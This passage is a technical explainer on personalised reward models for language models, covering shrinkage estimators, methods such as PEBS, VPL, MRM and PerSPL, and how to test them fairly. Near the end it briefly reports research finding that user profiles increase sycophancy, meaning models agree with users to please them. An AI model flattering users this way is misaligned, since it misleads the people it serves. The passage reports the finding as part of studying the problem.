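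A new user may also want something outside the range the model can represent. In PAL, every user has to be a mixture of the prototypes, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the most extreme prototypes have weights of −0.5 and 0.5 on warmth, the model can assign a weight of at most 0.5 to a user whose true weight is 1. The mixture for such a user ends up consisting entirely of one prototype, and the model's predictions for them stop improving as they answer more questions. If there are many such users, the developer needs to retrain the shared part of the model with their data.

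Finally, people contradict themselves when two responses are nearly equal, so a model that predicts 98% of their choices has probably found a shortcut, such as the stray punctuation in LoRe. Accuracy can also be inflated when the same response appears in both the training and test data, because a model can memorise which response won. RBD prevented this by holding out whole turns of a conversation instead of individual pairs.

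## Pulling a user's estimate towards the population

A user's own estimate is mostly noise after five comparisons, but it still contains some information. After 100, it is fairly accurate, though the population average can still improve it slightly. Partial pooling combines the user's estimate with the population average, weighting each according to the bias and variance from the break-even calculation.

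### The best weight on a user's own answers

Suppose again that warmth is the only feature. Let $\bar t$ be the population's average weight, known accurately from many users, and $x_i$ user $i$'s own estimate, with variance $v/n$. The partially pooled estimate is

$$\hat t_i=\bar t+\omega\,(x_i-\bar t).$$

Setting $\omega$ to 0 gives the pooled model and setting it to 1 gives a separate one. Noise in the user's own estimate adds $\omega^2v/n$ to the squared error. The pull towards the average adds $(1-\omega)^2$ times the user's squared distance from it, and that distance averages $T$ across users. The expected error is therefore

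$$E(\omega)=\omega^2\frac{v}{n}+(1-\omega)^2T,$$

which is lowest at

$$\omega=\frac{T}{T+v/n},\qquad E=\frac{T\,(v/n)}{T+v/n}.$$

The table uses $T=0.25$ and $v=4$, as before.

| Comparisons | Weight on own estimate | Error | Error of the better extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.25 (pooled) |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 (either) |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.034 | 0.04 (separate) |

Partial pooling always has a lower error than either the user's own estimate or the population average alone. With a single feature, the benefit is greatest at the break-even point, where partial pooling halves the error. The weight on the user's own estimate is $n/(n+v/T)$, so the population average counts for as much as $v/T=16$ comparisons by the user.

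To apply this to choices, a developer subtracts the penalty $(t-\bar t)^2/(2T)$ from the user's log-likelihood. If the average user is indifferent and someone picks the warmer response five times out of five, the estimate is 0.48 instead of infinity. The formula is also fairly accurate with so little data. If users' weights follow a normal distribution, it gives an expected error of 0.190 after five comparisons, and the exact value is 0.193.

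With several features, each should have its own penalty, stronger for features on which users differ less. In the earlier example where the variance halved from each feature to the next, choosing the best number of features gave an error of 0.205 with 50 comparisons and 0.091 with 200. Keeping every feature and shrinking each by the right amount lowers those errors to 0.134 and 0.066.

### Estimating the variances

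The formula needs $T$ and $v$, which the developer can estimate from the users' own data. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Users' separate estimates differ because the users differ and because each estimate is noisy, so their variance is about $T+v/n$. Subtracting the noise leaves

$$\hat T=\max\Big(0,\;\text{variance of the }x_i-\text{average }v/n\Big).$$

If 1,000 users make 16 comparisons each and their estimates have a variance of 0.5, subtracting 0.25 for noise gives $\hat T=0.25$, with a standard error of about 0.02. With only ten users, the standard error would be 0.24, and $\hat T$ could easily come out as zero.

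For choices, the noise $v$ comes from the earlier Bradley–Terry formula, which fails when some users' separate estimates are infinite. In that case, the developer can choose the $\bar t$ and $T$ that make everyone's choices most probable, after averaging over the weights each user might have, or try several penalties on held-out comparisons. The developer can roughly check $T$ with repeated questions: when users are close to indifferent and the responses differ by one unit, $T$ is about eight times the difference between how often users agree with themselves and how often they agree with others.

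A rough estimate of $T$ is usually good enough. At 16 comparisons, using half or double the true value raises the error only from 0.125 to 0.139. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proves that small mistakes in $T$ have only a second-order effect on the error. In the paper's simulation with 1,394 raters, having to estimate the variances increased the error by about 0.2%.

Empirical Bayes is closely related to a result that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Suppose $N$ users' estimates have normally distributed errors with the same known variance $s=v/n$. The version of their estimator that pulls towards the average uses

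$$\hat\omega=1-\frac{(N-3)\,s}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator has mean $(N-1)(T+s)$, so the fraction estimates $s/(T+s)$ and $\hat\omega$ estimates the best weight. With four or more users, the total expected squared error is lower than if each user kept their own estimate. This is true whatever the true weights are, so they need not come from a normal distribution. In the example with 16 comparisons per user, ten users are enough to lower the average error from 0.25 to 0.16, most of the way to the ideal 0.125.

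### Who loses from the pull

James and Stein's guarantee is for the total over all users, and some individuals do worse. For a user at distance $\delta$ from the average, the expected error is $\omega^2v/n+(1-\omega)^2\delta^2$. At the best overall weight, this is higher than the error of the user's own estimate when

$$\delta^2>2T+\frac{v}{n}.$$

Pulling a user's estimate towards the population gives a higher error than the pooled model when $\delta^2<T(v/n)/(T+2v/n)$. If users' weights follow a normal distribution, the shares of users for whom this happens are as follows:

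| Comparisons | Worse than with their own estimate | Worse than with the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 49% |
| 16 | 8% | 44% |
| 100 | 14% | 27% |

Partial pooling is less accurate than the pooled model for users near the average, because their noisy answers move them away from an estimate that already suited them. This adds at most 0.06 to their squared error with 16 comparisons. For users far from the average, partial pooling is less accurate than a separate model, and the difference can be much larger. With the same number of comparisons, a user three standard deviations from the average has an error of 0.63 under partial pooling and 0.25 with a separate model.

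The pull can also give a user the wrong response. Suppose the average weight on warmth is 1 and a user's true weight is −0.3. About one person in 200 has a weight that low or lower. After 16 comparisons, the estimate for this user averages +0.35, so the model will usually favour the warm reply, although the user prefers the blunt one. The average estimate only becomes negative after 54 comparisons from this user, however many other users are recruited.

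If unusual users resemble one another, the developer can pull each user's estimate towards the average of a likely group instead of the population average, as the soft groups described earlier do. But when unusual users have little in common, only their own answers can correct their estimates.

### Shrinking each rater's use of a scale

Raj's method, PEBS, applies these formulas to how people use a rating scale. One rater may give most answers 80 out of 100 and another 50, and one may use the whole scale while another stays near the middle. PEBS starts with a reward model fitted to everyone's choices and assumes that rater $j$'s rating of a response with reward $r$ is

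$$\alpha_j r+\beta_j+\text{noise}.$$

It fits the slope $\alpha_j$ and offset $\beta_j$ to each rater's ratings, then pulls both towards the population's values. The reward model doesn't change.

The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants with between 6 and 144 ratings each. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on held-out ratings.

| Calibration | Error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
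| None | 27.13 |
| Pooled | 25.52 |
| Separate | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS's error is 8.6% lower than the pooled error but only 1.7% lower than the separate error. Most of the benefit comes from calibrating each rater separately, because the two numbers this requires per rater are fairly easy to estimate. The offset's variance between raters is 115.7 and the ratings' noise variance is about 552, so the break-even point for the offset alone is around five ratings.

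Shrinkage matters more for raters with little data. Separate calibration needed 20 ratings per person to match pooled calibration, while PEBS beat pooling from five ratings onwards. At around three ratings, PEBS was worse than pooling. Under the formula, this shouldn't happen on average if the variances are correct, so the cause is probably having to estimate them or fitting a line to three points.

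The improvement comes mostly from accounting for which users give high marks. Shrinking only the offset lowered the error by 7.5%, and a gain of this kind appears even when the reward scores are scrambled. The gain fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations. In that stricter test, P-GenRM, which groups users into learned prototypes, reduced the error by 8.1%.

PEBS can't help a system choose between responses. As long as a rater's slope is positive, a higher reward means a higher predicted rating, so the ranking stays the same. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without PEBS. Comparisons also can't be used to estimate the offset, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. PEBS is useful when a product needs the rating itself, for example to hide answers that a user would probably rate below 40.

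Raj also uses the variances to forecast the gain before fitting the full method. With a single feature, the gain is $\omega T$, the difference between the pooled and partially pooled errors. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets of ratings. On MultiPref, where people compare responses on a five-point scale, the forecast was 18.0% and the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes this gap to answers that don't fit the assumption of normally distributed errors.

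He reports that PEBS helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, apparently compared with pooling, and recommends an audit of minority raters. But by the calculation above, the raters it hurts compared with pooling are mostly close to the average. Losses for unusual raters should appear in the comparison with separate calibration, where PEBS did better for 77.3% of raters. Six characteristics, including age, education and region, explained almost none of the differences between raters. Only gender had a reliable link with the offset, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variance.

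### A hidden variable for each user

A fixed formula works when a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a neural network to make the adjustment instead. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), gives each user a hidden vector $h$. A network called the encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons, $C_u$, and outputs a probability distribution $q(h\mid C_u)$ over that vector. The reward model takes $h$ as an extra input. Training maximises the average over users and comparisons of

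$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,h)-r(x,y^-,h)\big)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(h)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises moving away from $p(h)$, a distribution shared by all users. If $p$ is a standard normal distribution and $q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ in each dimension, the penalty is the sum over dimensions of $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. The $\mu^2/2$ part is the same kind of penalty that a shared-feature model puts on large weights. No fitting is needed for a new user, because the encoder turns their comparisons into a distribution in one step.

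Training can also fail through posterior collapse. If the hidden vector barely improves the predictions, the encoder can avoid the penalty by giving every user the distribution $p$, which makes the model a pooled one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* cites Kim and Kim (2026), who found this in VPL when users supply little feedback.

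Poddar and colleagues report that VPL outperformed existing methods by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found no such advantage on PRISM, where VPL predicted 64.3% of choices and a pooled model predicted 64.4%. Conflicts that researchers build into a dataset are probably much easier to learn than the differences between PRISM participants.

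### Accounting for uncertain users

Variational reward factorisation (VRF), the method in the paper that cites Kim and Kim, combines a distribution for each user with shared features. It calculates a user's weights as follows.

1. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, which gives more influence to comparisons with a small variance. The combined variance falls as the user supplies more comparisons.
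3. Each of the $K$ shared features also has a normal distribution. The closer it is to the user's distribution, the larger the user's weight on that feature. The weights are positive and sum to one.

Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between two responses on feature $k$. With the user's weights $w_k$, the differences have a mean $m=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k$ and a spread $s^2=\sum_k w_k(\Delta_k-m)^2$. Training minimises

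$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

plus a penalty that keeps the features apart and another that keeps users close to the features' distributions. The second penalty allows several centres, so it need not pull an unusual user towards the overall average.

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two features, and the first response scores 4 higher than the second on one feature and 2 lower on the other. An ordinary model would predict a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response, but VRF predicts 62%. Moving predictions closer to 50% in this way usually reduces the influence of such comparisons on training. The size of the adjustment depends on how the user's weights are spread over the features, rather than directly on the variance of the user's distribution. Someone who has clearly shown that they care about both features therefore gets the same adjustment as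 someone about whom the model has little information.

On simulated users with very different tastes, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. The gains on human choices were smaller. For unseen users, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6% on PRISM and from 60.4% to 62.4% on TL;DR, where each user seen in training had 150 comparisons. Predicted probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, where their average gap from the observed frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

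VRF's lead over the best competing method, PAL, was largest (1.9%) with a single comparison per user, in a test that used one to nine comparisons from each new PRISM user. One comparison provides very little information about a person, so much of the advantage probably comes from a better shared model. VRF also outperformed the other methods for users with low, medium and high estimated uncertainty. That is encouraging, but the users with the most uncertain estimates aren't necessarily the ones with the least accurate predictions.

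### A learned starting point

Cai and colleagues' method, meta reward modelling (MRM), learns the starting values for a new user's weights. In the main experiments, each user has just two weights, one for each of two shared reward functions.

1. Training begins with common starting weights $w_0$.
2. For each user, MRM takes one gradient step on a tenth of their comparisons: $w_u=w_0-\eta\nabla L_u(w_0)$, where $L_u$ is the Bradley–Terry loss.
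3. It measures the loss of $w_u$ on the user's other comparisons.
4. It adjusts $w_0$ and the shared reward functions to lower that loss across users.

A new user's weights start at $w_0$ and take one or a few steps on the comparisons they supply.

Stopping after a few steps also pulls a user's estimate towards the population. In the one-feature example, a single step of size $\eta$ on the summed loss moves the estimate a fraction $\eta n/v$ of the way from the population average to the user's own estimate. With $\eta=0.19$, a user with five comparisons gets the best weight, 0.24. But a user with 16 comparisons gets 0.76 when the best weight is 0.50, and for a user with 100 the step goes far past their own estimate. A fixed number of steps therefore has to be tuned to the amount of data, which a penalty adjusts to automatically.

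These experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step. This avoids overshooting but makes the first step about the same size for every user. On PRISM the learning rate was 0.001, so if the optimiser restarts for each user, their weights barely change unless the reward functions have very large values.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 TL;DR annotators. Each PRISM participant had about six conversations, half of which were used for training or adaptation. Half of the users in each dataset were unseen during training. Each unseen TL;DR annotator supplied 50 comparisons. The table gives overall accuracy when each seen TL;DR annotator supplied 100 training comparisons.

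| Model | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Separately trained weights | 63.1% | – |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% |

Comparing MRM using the older embeddings is fairer because most of the competing methods used them, and its gain over pooling is then about half the headline figure. Training each user's weights independently did worse than pooling, but learning the starting point for those weights made the results slightly better than pooling.

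It is less clear that the gain comes from personalisation. A single shared reward function ranks responses the same way for every user with a positive weight, yet adding a second function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. But accuracy for unseen users rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons, which suggests that their own answers helped.

MRM also gives more weight to users whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss by $\sigma((L_u-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold near the middle of the losses and $\gamma=0.5$. A user whose loss is 0.4 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.69, and one 0.4 below it gets 0.31. For the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users, MRM correctly predicted 37.9% of choices with this reweighting and 37.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits.

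An accuracy of 38% sounds as if the model has these people's preferences backwards, but the figure may be mostly chance. PRISM participants made a median of 19 comparisons, so half of them leaves about ten for testing. If the model predicted every user's choices with exactly 65% accuracy, luck alone would produce these results:

| Users | Expected from chance | MRM, unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
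| Worst 20% | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 53.2% |

The close match means the PRISM results can't show whether some people are really served worse than others. TL;DR annotators had far more test comparisons, and MRM also did better than the other methods for the worst-served tenth of them, but that tenth is only four of 40 people. Giving more weight to users with high losses is also risky, because some of them may have inconsistent preferences rather than unusual ones.

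### Adding unlabelled responses

*PerSPL* works in rounds and tries to learn more from a user's comparisons by adding responses that nobody has judged. Language models can write these easily.

1. Fit a shared-feature model to the users' comparisons.
2. For each user, use those comparisons to estimate how likely a response with a given score is to be a chosen one rather than a rejected one.
3. Score a large pool of single responses for that user. Label the ones that are very likely to be chosen as liked and the ones that are very likely to be rejected as disliked, and leave out the rest. These are pseudo-labels.
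4. Train a new model on the comparisons and pseudo-labels together, then repeat.

The third step compares responses to different prompts, which ordinary training doesn't prepare a reward model for. Scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt predict the same choice as scores of 1 and 0 on another, but the rejected response on the first prompt would look far better than the chosen response on the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average score of each pair near zero. From the second round, it minimises

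$$a\,L_{\text{comparisons}}+(1-a)\,L_{\text{pseudo}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises scores on the wrong side of the user's dividing line between liked and disliked responses. The main experiments used $\lambda=0.01$ and $a$ between 0.6 and 0.8.

Pseudo-labels can lower variance because the model has to give sensible scores to thousands of responses, not just the few that a user compared. Directions that 50 comparisons determine poorly may then vary less between samples. But the labels are the model's own guesses, so they add no information about what the user likes, and any mistaken guess is repeated thousands of times. If someone picks the warmer response 62% of the time, the confident labels may mark nearly all warm responses as liked, and training on them exaggerates the preference.

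The best test of the pseudo-labels compares PerSPL with the same model trained only on comparisons. It uses two versions each of HelpSteer2, where simulated users' choices come from human ratings of responses, and TL;DR, where people made the choices. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for seen users, who had 50 to 150 comparisons each. The gain was 0 to 0.6 points for unseen users, who each had 10 comparisons on HelpSteer2 and 50 on TL;DR. Without the penalty on average scores, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

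PerSPL's lead over other methods is often larger than this, so some of it must come from elsewhere. On TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per seen user, PerSPL predicted 70.7% of those users' choices and LoRe predicted 65.3%. PerSPL's model has the same form as LoRe's and still reached 69.5% without pseudo-labels or the extra penalty, so most of the gap comes from differences in how the researchers trained the two models.

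The unlabelled responses should resemble the ones users compared. In a test with simulated users and 20% of labels flipped, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the same language models wrote both the compared and the unlabelled responses, and 0.7 points when different models wrote all the unlabelled ones.

### When a plain penalty is enough

None of the main comparisons for VRF, MRM or PerSPL includes a shared-feature model with a carefully tuned penalty that pulls each user's estimate towards the population average, so they don't show how much the methods' extra components contribute. The table compares each method, on unseen users, with the pooled model tested alongside it. The TL;DR columns use the setting with 150 comparisons per seen user.

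| Method | PRISM, pooled | PRISM, method | TL;DR, pooled | TL;DR, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, in the MRM tests | 64.2% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 67.9% |
| VPL, in the VRF tests | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| VRF | 60.2% | 61.6% | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.2% | 64.9% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| PerSPL | – | – | 65.2% | 70.3% |

The pooled models differ by almost eight points on TL;DR, which is more than any method gains. They use different embeddings and training settings, so improving those is likely to be a better first step than using a more elaborate personalisation method.

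An encoder like VPL's is worth considering when a product has thousands of training users, tastes that a weighted sum can't describe, and new users who need a model immediately. Speed alone is a weak reason to choose one, because fitting a new user's weights took only about a tenth of a second in the VRF tests. VRF makes sense when the product needs reliable probabilities, or when users fall into several distinct clusters and a single average would be a poor target for everyone's estimates. MRM is most suitable when new users all supply about the same small number of comparisons. PerSPL is worth trying when comparisons are hard to collect and the developer already has many similar responses, as long as the developer also tests a version without pseudo-labels.

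The estimate of $T$ can also help a developer decide whether to try any of these methods. If $\hat T$ is close to zero for every feature, despite plenty of users, the features capture few differences between users, and adjusting the weights better won't help. The developer needs features that capture what people disagree about. This may have been the problem for RBD on PRISM and Community Alignment, where personal departures added nothing even with a tuned penalty. If each user has already made several times $v/T$ comparisons, their own data dominates and any sensible method will give similar weights.

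## Testing whether personalisation has paid

Several of the gains reported for personalised reward models came from a better shared model or an easy test. To find out whether information about the user helps, a developer needs a comparison in which nothing else differs.

### A fair comparison

The baseline should be a pooled model with the same embeddings, trainable layers and training comparisons as the personalised model, and the developer should tune both with equal care. The developer can get such a baseline by training the personalised architecture again with every comparison assigned to a single user ID.

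The choice of baseline can decide whether personalisation appears to help. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested seven personalised reward models on PRISM participants who were absent from the training data. A pooled model that computes its score from the end of the response predicted 64.5% of these participants' choices, more than any of the seven. Another pooled model, which averages a score over the whole response, predicted 59.2%, and four of the seven personalised models did better.

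The developer should test on held-out people as well as on held-out prompts from seen users. Repeating the test on new people with 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 comparisons from each gives a curve of accuracy against comparisons per user. The break-even point is where that curve crosses the pooled model's accuracy. Testing with only one number of comparisons can easily mislead. In Barreto and colleagues' tests with artificial users, the same method did worse than pooling with five comparisons per user and better with ten.

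If several people have judged the same pairs, the developer can also test the models on the pairs they disagree about. *TasteRoute* (2026) did this for generated videos, using held-out pairs on which two annotators made opposite choices. A model that ignores the user must be right for one annotator and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50%, and improving the shared part of a model can't raise that figure. The personalised model scored 55.2%, which is a small gain, but noise limits what any model could achieve. If users differed as mildly as in the earlier example with $T=0.25$, many of the opposite choices would be accidents, and even a model that knew everyone's true weights would score only about 63%.

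An average over users can also hide differences between them. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared assistants' responses with and without a profile of the user. Expressive users preferred the response based on their profile 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, but lenient users only 43.9%, and people who gave few or no reactions less than 40%. Length may explain part of the difference. Most assistants shortened their responses when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened them, the less people liked the result. GPT-5.5 didn't systematically shorten its responses, and it was the only assistant whose profile-based responses were preferred by all five kinds of user. A test should therefore report the length of the responses as well as who preferred them.

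### What ten test comparisons can show

Results for each user are useful only if each user has enough test comparisons. Suppose a model predicts a user's choices with either 60% or 70% accuracy, and the developer has ten comparisons to find out which. At 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{10}}=0.155,$$

or 15.5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference the developer is looking for. The natural rule is to decide on 70% if the model gets at least seven right. When the true accuracy is 60%, the model still gets seven or more right 38% of the time. When it is 70%, the model gets six or fewer right 35% of the time. The rule is wrong more than a third of the time in both cases.

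To have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of 70%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is really 60%, the developer needs about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 180$$

test comparisons from that one person. The median participant in PRISM made 19 comparisons in total.

Testing a pooled and a personalised model on the same comparisons doesn't reduce this number much, because only comparisons on which their predictions differ help to show which is more accurate. If the models differ on a fifth of comparisons, detecting a ten-point gain in accuracy for one user takes around 155 comparisons in total.

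Charts showing which users gain or lose accuracy from personalisation can be mostly noise. Suppose the personalised and shared models are equally accurate for every user but disagree on a fifth of comparisons. If each user is tested on ten comparisons, about 35% of users will appear to gain at least ten percentage points from personalisation, and another 35% will appear to lose at least as much.

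An average over many users is much more precise, as long as the developer treats users as the sampling unit. With $N$ test users and $n$ test comparisons each, the standard error of the average accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_b+V_w/n}{N}},$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of true accuracy between users and $V_w$ is the variance within a user. Take 100 users with 50 test comparisons each, an average accuracy of 65% and a standard deviation of 10 points between users. Treating the 5,000 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure is 1.2.

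To compare two models, the developer should calculate the gain for each user and base the confidence interval on how much those gains vary between users. The TL;DR tests covered the five busiest annotators. If their measured gains had a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for the average gain in the wider population would be about ±2.5 points, even with thousands of comparisons from each annotator.

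### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM and TL;DR, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The methods included a pooled model, separate models, VPL, Li and colleagues' reward model with a learned embedding for each user, and a method that puts a user's three most relevant past choices in the prompt. Another was group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains an extra network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

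User embeddings gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets, and separate models came second, up to 6% behind. The gap between methods depended on how much the users disagreed. Dong and colleagues report a gap of up to 36% when users disagreed strongly, but on TL;DR all methods except one performed about equally well. The exception was putting a user's past choices in the prompt, which did little better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too weak to infer a person's tastes from examples.

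The 36% is the difference between methods, so it isn't necessarily what a developer would gain by replacing a pooled model. P-SOUPS also contains opposite preferences, which guarantee that a pooled model does badly. Separate models came second because P-SOUPS has at least 8,800 samples per user, more than any ordinary chatbot user will supply.

Results for individual users were more informative on Personal-LLM, which has one clear minority user. The pooled model failed for this user, while a separate model captured the user's preferences. The model with user embeddings had the best average but captured this user's preferences only partly.

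With only 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO was nearly as accurate for new users in the Personal-LLM dataset as separate models trained on the full data. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than fitting one model to everyone's data. But GPO didn't learn the preferences in the P-SOUPS dataset, even with more data, so its success on Personal-LLM doesn't make it a safe choice for other datasets.

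### Losses in safety and general ability

Dong and colleagues also checked whether personalisation damages a reward model. They started with one that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned a copy for each user, and tested the copies on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores a good response above a bad one. Fine-tuning on TL;DR changed little. Fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM made the copies better at predicting their users' choices but up to 20% worse at safety and reasoning.

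These are losses in scoring responses, and a language model trained on the scores might lose more or less. They also combine the effect of personalisation with that of fine-tuning on a narrow set of comparisons, which can make a model forget other skills, whoever made the comparisons. Fine-tuning a pooled model on the same data and measuring its loss would show how much of the damage comes from personalisation.

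Systems that put information about the user in the prompt can have similar problems without any fine-tuning. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, by Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, found that telling a language model who the user is affects the safety of its responses and its performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In tests of 13 language models, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that user profiles and stored memories made three problems worse. Performance fell by an average of 45.9% on irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% on preference narrowing and 61.7% on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

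A developer can limit some of these risks by handling safety outside the personalised part of the system. For example, a shared model can reject unsafe responses before the user's own reward model ranks the rest. It also makes sense to run the same safety and reasoning tests for users with unusual weights as for the average user, because average results may not show the worst cases.

### From predicting choices to writing responses

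A reward model is only useful if it leads to better responses. Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which uses the reward as the language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens, adds $\lambda$ times the user's reward to the log-probability of each, and picks the token with the highest total. Every user can then share one language model.

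To test whether this combination reflects the user's preferences, they define policy accuracy. For a response $y$ with tokens $y_1,y_2,\ldots$, the score is

$$s_u(y\mid x)=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Policy accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Suppose the rewards favour the chosen response by 1.5 in total and $\lambda=1$, but its log-probability is −42, against −40 for the rejected one. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but the combined score favours the rejected response by 0.5.

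The table shows results on TL;DR with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures, but most of the other reward models made the language model's own ranking worse. The users in this test have one of two opposite styles, so the data probably resembles the simulated version of TL;DR in which some annotators always prefer the longer summary. Length may also affect the scores directly, since the formula sums log-probabilities over the whole response, while the unguided language model's score is a per-token average.

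Rezk and colleagues report rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.08 to 0.31 between the two kinds of accuracy on TL;DR. A $\tau$ of 0.08 means that the two measures put 54% of pairs of methods in the same order. But only eight methods have both figures. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would give a $\tau$ with a standard deviation of 0.29, so these correlations can't rule out a moderate relationship.

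Their PRISM results need similar caution. The main comparison used only one test choice from each of 139 people, because measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation. The pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of these choices correctly, more than any personalised model, but only 64.5% of those in the full test set. The gap is more than three standard errors, so the 139 choices were probably not typical. On policy accuracy, the pooled model scored 64.5% and VPL scored between 63.8% and 66.4%, depending on the size of the language model. VPL was ahead with the two smaller language models and behind with the two larger ones, but none of these differences is meaningful with only 139 choices.

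Policy accuracy still measures how a system ranks existing text. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test the text a system writes, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The system writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the real one.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
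| Pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| The author's own examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The columns give the language model's size in billions of parameters. The pooled reward model predicted 85.0% of the preferences in this dataset and LoRe 65.6%, yet the titles generated with their guidance were equally good. What LoRe had learned about individual authors had almost no effect on the titles. With the two larger language models, retrieving relevant examples of the author's earlier choices worked better than any reward model, and Rezk and colleagues recommend it over reward models at that size. Policy accuracy didn't predict title quality any better than reward-model accuracy did.

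However, Pref-LaMP is a poor test of whether people's preferences differ. The rejected title in each pair comes from another paper with a similar abstract, so a pooled model can often detect the mismatch without any information about the author. The examples in the prompt also contain titles the author wrote, which reveal much more than a choice between two chatbot responses. This may be why examples worked here but failed in the tests by Dong and colleagues and by Barreto and colleagues.

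The same experiment also shows why a reward model shouldn't judge responses it helped to write. The pooled model rated the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 improved by at most 1.6 points. The judge should be another model or, preferably, the users.

The link between accuracy and results is weak for general reward models too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that the two had only a weak positive correlation, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of different quality.

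### Tests based on what a user wanted

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, taken from a dataset that records what each person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the person's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5.

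| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user information | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork 8B, no user information | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The personalised models mostly did worse than general ones given no information about the user. But the dataset has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from a person's answers to several questions. The comparison with the fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model is fairer. GPO and VPL beat it by six to ten points in two subjects and were slightly behind in the third.

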